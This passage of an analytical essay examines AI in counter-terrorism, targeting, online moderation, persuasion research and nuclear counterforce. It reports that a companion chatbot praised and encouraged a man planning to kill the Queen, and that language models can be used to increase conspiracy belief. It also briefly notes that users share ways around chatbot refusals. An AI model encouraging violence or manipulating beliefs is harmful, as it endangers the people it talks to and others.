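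Jonas and Harper support this with an experiment by Hank Asher, whose company Seisint sold information about people. After the September 2001 attacks, Asher searched his data for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. He produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, and five of them were hijackers. They point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong, even though Asher made it after the attacks, when he knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated.

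The list was still far better than chance. One in 240 people on it was a hijacker, compared with about one in 15 million American residents. But hindsight probably explains much of that improvement, and no one can tell how much.

The best reply came a month later from Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to a US Senate committee. Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, accepts the arithmetic. In his example, a program that is 99.9% accurate searches 300 million Americans for 3,000 terrorists and flags about 100 innocent people for every terrorist it finds. But he objects that no sensible agency would rely on a single search.

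Instead, an agency would begin with a group at higher risk and put it through several tests, collecting more data only on people flagged by the previous one. It might search all frequent-flyer accounts for those used by more than one person, then check those accounts for links to a suspect. The connections of the people it found could lead to plotters whom an earlier test had missed. Attacks are too rare to provide much training data, so Taipale would train programs on the more common steps that come before one, such as identity fraud, money transfers, weapons purchases and scouting targets.

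Screening in stages could help enormously if the stages were independent. Suppose each test catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table shows the results for 100 million people, including 1,000 plotters, if the program flags only those who fail every test.

| Number of independent tests | Plotters flagged | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
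| 1 | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 810 | 10,000 | 7% |
| 3 | 729 | 100 | 88% |

Real tests would overlap, so a migrant who sends money home, shares a flat and often flies to a country at war could fail all three for the same innocent reason. Searching for precursor acts has a similar weakness, since nearly everyone who commits identity fraud does it for money. Taipale cites research on models of such systems and concedes that only real-world trials could show whether the drawbacks would be acceptable.

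The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Taipale's most convincing example depends on a link to someone already under suspicion, which Jonas and Harper would call a subject-based search. Jonas had also written that data mining could help rank people who already interested investigators, such as the hundreds of thousands in the United States with expired visas. The two sides still disagree about searches that begin with no lead. Taipale's method is much better suited to finding large plots, which leave links between people, than a lone attacker with a knife.

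In written answers after the same hearing, Harper (2007) complained that secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

### What newer systems have found

Some evidence has since come from Quiet Skies, a programme the United States started in 2010. It sent undercover air marshals to follow travellers who, according to The Arab American News, were on no formal watchlist. It chose them by their behaviour or their connections to persons of interest. The Washington Examiner reports that Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, ended the programme in June 2025 and said it had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single attack. Noem was also accusing the previous administration of using Quiet Skies against its political enemies, so she had a motive to belittle it. And because attacks on American airliners were so rare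 in those years, even an effective programme might not have stopped one. Still, no one seems to have published evidence that Quiet Skies worked.

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* reports a European Commission assessment which found that automated analysis of passenger data wrongly identified five out of every six people it picked out. EDRi campaigns against such surveillance, but the figure comes from the Commission, which supports it. One correct match in six would be a good result if a clerk could dismiss the other five at a desk, but a terrible one if an officer were about to arrest someone.

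Banks have to report suspicious transactions, and software produces most of the initial alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and sent the government some 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, the police followed up a median of 4% of reports. That suggests roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts, mostly about money laundering rather than terrorism. The reports are probably more useful than this suggests, because the banks wanted lighter rules and agencies can use a report without contacting the bank.

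In 2013, Chicago police used a list of 426 people whom a program had ranked as most likely to be involved in a shooting, largely because officers had arrested them alongside people who were later shot. A 2016 evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood found that only three of the 405 people killed in the city over about a year were on the list. People on the list were almost 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but more than 99% of them were not killed. A program for predicting terrorism would have fewer cases to learn from, since Chicago had hundreds of killings a year, far more than any country has terrorist plots.

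Matching a face to a wanted person is much easier. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and only ten false alerts. Most of those arrested were suspects in ordinary crimes. The cameras recognise only people officers already put on a list, so they can't find an unknown terrorist.

The best available evidence of stopped attacks also comes from searches for particular people. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each, and then search the collection for named Americans. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes an official report that credits such searches with stopping several threats to lives and infrastructure. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog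 backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the oversight board that produced the report had only one member left, and the supporting cases are classified.

The accuracy of a search of this kind depends on the accuracy of its list. The main US terrorist watchlist contains more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. HSToday's *GAO* summarises findings that officials sometimes mistake people for someone on the list, or leave names on it for too long, and that the people affected may miss flights. In 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. A judge later found that an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form, an error that even perfect face recognition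 would not have caught.

### When the suspect becomes a target

An "intelligent drone" like the one Inner Light imagines would need to be told whom to look for. Israel's army had a system for this in Gaza called Lavender, according to intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine +972. Fortune (2024) summarises their account. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point its list of potential targets contained as many as 37,000 people. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said.

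Longreads (2024) reproduces part of the investigation. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and usually bombed people at home at night, when their families were there.

If a tenth of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people, even though its false-positive rate in a population of more than two million would be under 0.2%. Another officer, quoted by Common Dreams, said most mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". Checking that the target was male would have caught none of these mistakes, because the person with the phone was also male.

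Israel's army rejected the account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that its systems were merely tools for analysts, and that it struck only military targets. The Conversation quotes the army's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. The army could have had this rule even if the officers accurately described what they did.

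The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence source who said it was "not feasible at all" to have a person review every AI-generated target. But an army could find 100 analysts, and they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 targets in less than five weeks (18,500 hours of work in total). The army would have had to bomb more slowly, and a real investigation might take much longer than half an hour.

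American forces have used AI against terrorist groups since at least 2019. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began by training software to recognise objects in drone video. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a vehicle carrying a Syrian farm worker and two friends, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. A ground commander called in an attack that killed the friends, and the worker lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software may have been right that there was a vehicle, but it couldn't show the commander why the men were there.

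*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence in US operations for supporters' claim that such systems will save civilians by being more accurate. In Somalia, both strikes and civilian deaths increased after the US began using Maven there. Policy changes also contributed, as Bureau of AI notes, so the increase doesn't show that AI caused the deaths, but it does make it hard to claim that AI saved civilians.

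### The school at Minab

The most closely examined case comes from a war against a state. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to United Nations and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

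Maven had by then grown into a system that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies and ranks targets, and recommends weapons. It includes Anthropic's Claude. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Each review may have taken longer than that, because many teams could work at once and some targets had been on lists for years. Maven's object recognition is roughly 60% accurate, according to Military Times. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers scored about 84%.

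The strike on the school apparently resulted from an outdated target database rather than poor object recognition. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and the database still listed it as military. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people had made the mistake and that AI might have prevented it by comparing old and new satellite images. An internet search would also have found the school.

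A Pentagon investigation reportedly spread the blame more widely. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, its findings included outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack. That answers the charge that a machine chose the school, but a commander relying on a seven-year-old photograph can still approve the wrong building. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that targeting may now outpace human checks.

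Both explanations are probably right. The false record was a human failure, and speed made it less likely that someone would catch it. A simple rule requiring a recent human check of every building on a target list could have helped more than a better classifier. Under that rule, at 1,000 targets a day, commanders would also have had to accept delays to many strikes on real bases.

### What European law forbids

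Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. This roughly follows Jonas and Harper's distinction, since it allows police to use software to develop a lead but not to create suspicion from a profile. However, an agency could add one weak fact to a profile and claim that its prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling.

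The Act also exempts systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Intelligence services do much of the counterterrorism work, so the ban may not apply where governments are most tempted to search whole populations. The exemption would not cover a police force's use of the same system against ordinary crime.

The EU's Court of Justice set further limits in 2022, when it upheld the screening of air passengers but interpreted the rules narrowly. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog (2023), the court acknowledged the "fairly substantial number" of false positives and said that the system's suitability depends on people checking the matches properly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* adds that the court required clear, objective criteria for those checks and cut the storage of most passengers' data from five years to six months.

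The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own screening criteria without human review. Another essay on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls this passage ambiguous. The passage clearly excludes a program that rewrites its rules every night, but it might allow one that learned its rules from old data, provided that a person approved them and they then stayed fixed. That approval would mean little, though, if the rules combined hundreds of features in a way that no official could follow.

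In 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law on software that links police databases and found one in Hesse unconstitutional. Both laws let police analyse data for preventive purposes without a sufficiently specific danger. In terms of the alarm formula, the court in effect required police to raise the base rate before they searched.

### Discrimination and dissent

The formula also shows why profiling by religion or ethnicity tempts investigators. Suppose that half of the 1,000 plotters belong to a minority of one million people. If the program searches only that minority, it flags 495 plotters and 1,000 harmless people, so about a third of its flags are right instead of 1%. But it misses all 500 plotters outside the minority, and all the innocent suspects come from one community. If members of that community then stop talking to the police, investigators lose the tips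 that improve a search most.

A program can discriminate without using religion or ethnicity. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police search people in one of them twice as often. They will record about twice as many offences there, and a program trained on those records will send police back to the same streets. Ashwini K.P., the UN special rapporteur on racism, warned in a 2024 report that predictive policing can worsen the over-policing of racial and ethnic minorities. Facial recognition may also misidentify people from some groups more often than others. Eight of the ten people London's cameras wrongly flagged were Black, though ten cases are too few to measure the difference reliably.

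Governments can also turn these powers on critics. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, reported in 2019 that about two-thirds of the relevant complaints her office had sent to governments since 2005 concerned security measures against civil society. Campaign groups know how to contact the UN, so they are probably over-represented, but the number shows that such cases are common. They also occur in democracies. According to Nextgov, the FBI has admitted improperly searching Section 702 data for people arrested at the 2020 racial-justice protests and people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot. Those searches targeted particular people, so avoiding population-wide scoring doesn't prevent this abuse, but requiring a judge to approve each search might.

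People whom a system wrongly flags need a way to challenge the decision. The Court of Justice said that passengers must be told enough to decide whether to go to court. In the United States, people on the watchlist have trouble contesting their inclusion because the government keeps the evidence classified, as PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025) acknowledges. In some terrorism cases, Britain partly solves this problem by appointing a security-cleared lawyer to examine the secret evidence and argue against it. But after seeing the evidence, the lawyer generally can't discuss the case with the accused, who may be the only person able to explain an odd journey or a borrowed phone.

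## Countering terrorist recruitment online

Watchlists and data searches are used once someone already looks dangerous. Recruitment happens earlier and often involves children. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the EU in 2025. At least 130 of those arrested were 18 or younger, and the youngest was 12. According to a study reported by Euronews (2026), radicalisation used to take months or years but can now take weeks or days, partly because algorithms promote short propaganda videos.

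Companies use AI to remove propaganda before many people see it. Researchers are also testing whether chatbots can persuade people to give up some of the beliefs that recruiters exploit.

### One video from upload to appeal

Suppose a man films himself stabbing strangers, and the video starts to spread. A moderator at one platform confirms what it shows, and software converts it into a hash, a string of numbers that identifies the video. The platform adds the hash to a database that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit, maintains for its 39 member companies. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash, and the companies share no data about their users.

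The next day, someone uploads a slightly cropped copy to platform B. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use "perceptual" hashes, which depend on how a picture looks. One of them, PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, records a picture's coarse pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. Software typically treats two pictures as a match if they differ in at most 31 of the 256 places. Two random strings would differ in 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of

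$$\sqrt{256\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=8$$

so a match by pure chance would be about 12 standard deviations from the average. Real pictures aren't random, but false matches between unrelated ones should still be rare. For a video, the software can hash a series of frames.

Heavier editing can prevent a match. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) says the database holds about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item, presumably because of altered copies and different hashing methods.

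If a video is new, or too altered for hash matching to recognise, a classifier has to detect it. Developers train the classifier on examples that moderators have labelled, so it can learn to associate certain flags, weapons, songs or phrases with propaganda. It makes more mistakes than hash matching, because a news report about an attack may contain all of these.

GIFCT describes a process in which platform B sends the matching video to a human reviewer and then acts under its own rules. A match doesn't automatically remove anything from another member's site. If platform B deletes the video, the user can appeal, perhaps by explaining that the clip came from a documentary.

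In the EU, a user who loses an appeal to a platform can go to an independent dispute body. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one such body overturned the platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of its rulings. The rulings covered all kinds of content, and some platforms lost by default because they never sent the post in question.

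An authority in the EU can order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour. The EU's agency for fundamental rights points out that the company cannot contest the order before complying, and found that small companies in particular are likely to defer to the authorities. Police more often send "referrals", asking a company to check a post against its own rules. Europol and national authorities assessed 81,862 items of suspected terrorist content in 2025 and sent 61,412 referrals to 99 companies.

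### How often platforms get it wrong

Meta has for years reported that it finds around 99% of the terrorist content it removes from Facebook before any user reports it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this "proactive rate" as a share of the content the company acted on. If Meta removed 1,000 terrorist videos, found 990 of them itself and missed another 1,000, the rate would be 99%, although its software had caught only about half of the 2,000 terrorist videos.

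The figures for wrongful removals need the same care. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in twelve is a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower error rate, with less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter wrongly removed. Both can be true because the second figure is a share of all posts, which number in the hundreds of billions and are nearly all harmless. Even so, 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million. Neither figure is specific to terrorism.

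Germany publishes separate figures for terrorist content. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) reports that German hosting companies removed 10,562 items in 2025 under special measures against such content. Users made 42 complaints, and the companies reinstated seven items, so at least seven removals were mistakes. If the other removals had been wrong as often as those that users complained about, there would have been about 1,760 mistakes in total, but nobody checked the other removals.

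A mistake in the shared database can spread to many platforms. GIFCT's members have given feedback on only about 2% of the database's hashes, though nearly all of that feedback agreed with the labels. However, about three-quarters of the hashes labelled for behaviour concern the glorification of terrorism, which FRA's interviewees said is especially hard to separate from lawful political opinion. FRA also reports that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny.

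Removing extremist content can also delete evidence of crimes. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied partly on videos of executions posted on social media. The same year, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and Syrian activists soon complained that it had deleted their recordings of attacks on civilians. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that 619 (11%) of 5,396 pieces of online content cited as evidence in its reports had disappeared. It could not tell how many the platforms had removed and how many the users had.

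A classifier may correctly detect that a video shows an execution but not who posted it or why. European law requires companies to keep removed terrorist content for six months, but war-crimes investigations take years. An archive open only to investigators would let platforms hide such footage from the public without destroying it. Hiding it would also spare the victims' relatives from coming across it, which is as good a reason to take it down as any effect on recruitment.

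That effect is uncertain, because propagandists adapt. Europol says they edit official material to avoid detection, post audio, which is harder to moderate, and keep backup channels on decentralised services where no company can delete everything. Not every large platform shares hashes, either. X left GIFCT in 2025. A few months earlier, Ireland's media regulator had found X, TikTok and Instagram "exposed" to terrorist content, according to O'Keefe's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

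### Redirection and conversation

In 2016, Google's sister company Jigsaw and the counter-extremism firm Moonshot tried to reach people who were already looking for Islamic State propaganda. When someone searched for certain phrases, the companies showed an advertisement that led to videos of people such as disillusioned former members and clerics who rejected the group. Over eight weeks, about 320,000 people watched roughly half a million minutes of video, an average of about a minute and a half each. RAND, an American research institute, later evaluated a similar campaign in the United States. People clicked on the advertisements about as often as they click on ordinary ones, but RAND could not tell whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

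A chatbot can respond to the specific reasons a person gives for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give the evidence that convinced them, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute their evidence, while others talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% among those whose theory the model had challenged. In the first of the two experiments, the effect was still present when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

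*Science*, which published the study, later warned readers about its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the screening rules in the paper differed from those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still report a fall of about 20%. The effect is probably real, since Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, and his students also reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

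The trial closest to extremist beliefs concerned conspiracy theories about Jews, which several terrorists have cited to justify their attacks. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one such theory. In January 2025, some of them discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their belief fell 13.1 points more than that of people who talked about working from home, and 9.3 points more than that of people who only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. About half of the effect remained a month later. Among the 266 participants who disliked Jews at the outset, the conversation also warmed attitudes toward Jews by about 7 points out of 100. But it worked less well on the most antisemitic participants, who would matter most for preventing attacks.

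The chatbot is less effective just after an event, when there are fewer facts to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it on conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and reports that belief fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation.

### From a belief to an attack

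These effects are modest for the individual. In the study by Rabb and colleagues, average belief fell from about 82 to 67 points, so the typical participant was fairly sure of the theory beforehand and still thought it was probably true afterwards. The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, which the conversation did not reduce. However, support was only about 12 out of 100 in the comparison group, so it had little room to fall.

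No trial could easily measure the effect on attacks themselves. Suppose one believer in 100,000 would carry out an attack within a year, and a conversation halved that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need nearly five million believers in each group:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.00001+0.000005)}{(0.00001-0.000005)^2}\approx 4.7\text{ million}$$

(The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.) Researchers therefore have to measure something more common, such as sympathy for violence or contact with an extremist group, and assume that reducing it leads to fewer attacks.

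The people in these trials had also agreed to take a survey. If a recruiter has taught someone to distrust outsiders, that person may refuse to talk to a chatbot, or may see it as part of the conspiracy, as Rabb and colleagues acknowledge.

A chatbot that corrects false beliefs would have little to say to some young attackers, because they have hardly any ideology to refute. Europol describes teenagers with a superficial grasp of ideology, and online groups whose members want status or are drawn to violence for its own sake. Prevent, the British programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism, received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana before he murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. Staff closed his case each time, and a later review found that they had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology.

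### AI in the hands of recruiters

Terrorists already use AI, mostly for publicity. According to Europol, they generate images, audio and video, and use chatbots to spread propaganda, boost recruitment and do preliminary research for attacks. Much of the AI-made material is hateful but legal because most tools refuse to produce anything explicitly terrorist, though users share ways to get around the refusals. Lithuania's security service, VSD, reports in *Islamist terrorist organisations and their followers are targeting minors* that Islamist groups use AI to make violent content that appeals to children. Newly generated images match no existing hash, so detecting them depends on a less reliable method than hash matching.

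AI's ability to persuade people in conversation may become a bigger concern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

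The AI seems to have won by producing more information faster. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Counter-recruiters may therefore not have an advantage just because they tell the truth.

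*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found in an experiment that a version of GPT-4o without safeguards could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it. The standard version was nearly as effective at promoting conspiracies. Telling the model to use only accurate claims made it much less effective at this, but a recruiter would not give it that instruction.

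A shift of a few points on a policy question is far from a willingness to kill, so the gap between belief and violence limits recruiters too. The participants were also paid to stay in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and the effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But fading probably favours whoever talks to the person more often. A human recruiter has time for perhaps a few dozen lonely teenagers, while a chatbot could write to thousands of them every evening, and a recruiter needs only a few to respond.

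One case shows how such a relationship might work, even without a recruiter. Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot before he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It encouraged him at a point when a friend might have called for help, although he was mentally ill and the chatbot did not give him the idea.

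### Helping the person at risk

Of the uses of AI considered so far, persuasion comes closest to compassion in the ordinary sense. A good conversation treats a 15-year-old who shares execution videos as someone in trouble who can still be helped, whereas a watchlist treats the same teenager as a danger to others. Such a conversation shows the concern for suspects and enemies that a consistent argument from compassion requires. The chatbot need not sound compassionate. The model that Rabb and colleagues used improved attitudes towards Jews by correcting factual errors, without asking anyone to imagine another person's feelings.

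Critics could fairly call this manipulation, however well intended, if a government ran chatbots that posed as sympathetic strangers or made up persuasive evidence. Neither seems necessary. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, reports that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human. The facts seem to matter more than the speaker, so an operator should be able to disclose that the speaker is an AI, and what it is for, without making the conversations much less effective.

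Even when a chatbot is honest, some people may be giving in rather than changing their minds for good reasons if its 37 claims persuade mainly because nobody can check them all. A slower chatbot that offered a few claims with sources would treat people with more respect, but would probably persuade fewer of them.

The more serious objection is that finding the people who need help could require secret monitoring. A search advertisement responds to a phrase and doesn't require anyone to record who typed it. A system that scanned private messages for signs of radicalisation would reach more people at risk, but it would have to read everyone's messages and score the people who wrote them, which would produce false alarms. A teenager who suspected this would also have good reason to avoid the service.

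The same problem arises once the conversation has begun, because a user may say something that sounds like a plan for an attack. Software that reported every such remark to the police would mostly report harmless teenagers. Human counsellors keep what they hear confidential unless someone is in immediate danger, and they explain this at the start. A chatbot could follow the same rule if a trained person, rather than the software, decided when to break confidence.

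## How protective tools can also serve attack

Specialists call a tool, method or dataset "dual use" if it can serve both protection and attack. For example, a chatbot that talks one teenager out of a conspiracy theory could persuade another to believe it. Kurzweil gives the example of a drone that flies medicine to a hospital cut off by rain and later carries a bomb to the same hospital.

A protective tool can lead to harm in at least four ways:

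- Someone uses the same output for an attack. A map that shows inspectors where missiles are also shows where to aim.
- Someone gives the same software the opposite goal, such as finding poisons instead of avoiding them.
- A test of a defence reveals its gaps to attackers.
- The owner extends a system to new purposes or new people.

A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. Restricting access to a program, for instance, keeps outsiders from reversing its goal but doesn't stop its owner from using it to target new people.

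### From counting missiles to targeting them

An inspector needs to know how many launchers a country has, and a warning officer needs to know whether any are preparing to fire. Someone planning a counterforce attack needs to know the current location of each one. These tasks differ mainly in how recent and precise the data must be, so improving satellites and software for the first two also brings them closer to being usable for the third.

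Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that nuclear weapons are becoming easier to destroy. States have protected them by hardening their shelters, hiding them and building many. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. At the higher rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact on average, and firing two at each would leave about two.

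Hiding therefore matters more than it did, but better sensors and faster data processing are making it harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Lieber and Press conclude that it should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They also point out that modern conventional war depends on the same surveillance and precise weapons. A government therefore can't give up the ability to find launchers without giving up much of what its army uses to find tanks. According to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the United States, China and Russia already use the search for mobile missiles as a model project for bringing AI into targeting.

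Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in the air. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report calculations by their research institute, RAND, that covering one launcher would take three large warheads from a submarine ten minutes away, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by. Even then, the chance to attack would last only minutes.

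The defender can also hide its missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined an American plan for radar satellites and doubted that they could follow China's mobile launchers continuously if crews took fairly simple countermeasures. But Li did not think the launchers were certain to survive a large nuclear attack, so neither country could be confident of the outcome.

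Missile submarines are probably safer. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, had already objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American submarines were vulnerable. History supports Lieber and Press in one respect, since the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War, but those submarines were noisier than today's.

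### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1-p^{100}$$

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.997% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

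A system that succeeds nine times in ten would be excellent by the standards of most military technology, but an attacker relying on it would almost certainly still face retaliation. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100 targets, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9995 of destroying each one.

The launchers' chances of survival are probably not independent, however, because one cause can expose or protect many launchers at once. On the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could catch them together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attack catches all 100 launchers at their bases and destroys them, and that otherwise it destroys each one independently with probability 0.889. Each launcher's overall chance of being destroyed is still 0.9,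 but the chance of destroying all of them rises from about one in 38,000 to one in ten.

Shared causes also make failure worse for the attacker. If *p* is 0.99 because the tracking system works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely the other 1%, the chance that any launcher survives is only 1%, but in that case all 100 survive. A cheap decoy that fools the classifier could cause such a failure, and the attacker might not discover it until the other side retaliated.

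AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists what else the attacker would have to do at the same time, including destroying submarines within minutes and preventing the victim from launching on warning. A cyberattack on the victim's command network might delay the response long enough to help with several of these. But nobody can test such an attack on a real nuclear network without risking an accidental war, as the podcast summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI may improve an attacker's chances, but that near-certainty of success would remain extremely hard to reach.

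Missile defence makes a first strike easier for the country that has it. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit by pimpale's figures. They could do almost nothing against hundreds of incoming warheads, but if a US first strike had left the victim with only ten, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. It would then have about a 96% chance of stopping each one, if the misses were independent and there were no decoys. A rival that sees both the tracking system and the interceptors may reasonably worry about the combination.

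### Fear of a strike that may not be possible

A government may react to the threat of a disarming strike without believing that the strike would work. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be dangerous if rivals merely think it capable, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A rival can't see the attacker's error rate, so it has to plan for the possibility that *p* is higher than its own engineers believe, and for an attacker overconfident enough to strike.

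Russia shows what such a reaction could look like. According to Geist and Lohn, it once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Its leaders' worries that the United States could track the mobile missiles seem to have helped change that plan. Russia went back to building a large silo-based missile, which it would probably have to fire during an attack or lose. It also began developing a nuclear-powered underwater drone to evade American defences. Russia made both decisions before anyone had demonstrated the ability to find all its mobile launchers.

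*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the next step, in which nuclear powers move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take more and more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. One side's better tracking system could therefore undo the benefits of the other's better warning system. A contributor to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* fears that the attacker could use conventional weapons, which would make the threat more believable because the attacker wouldn't have to be the first to use a nuclear weapon.

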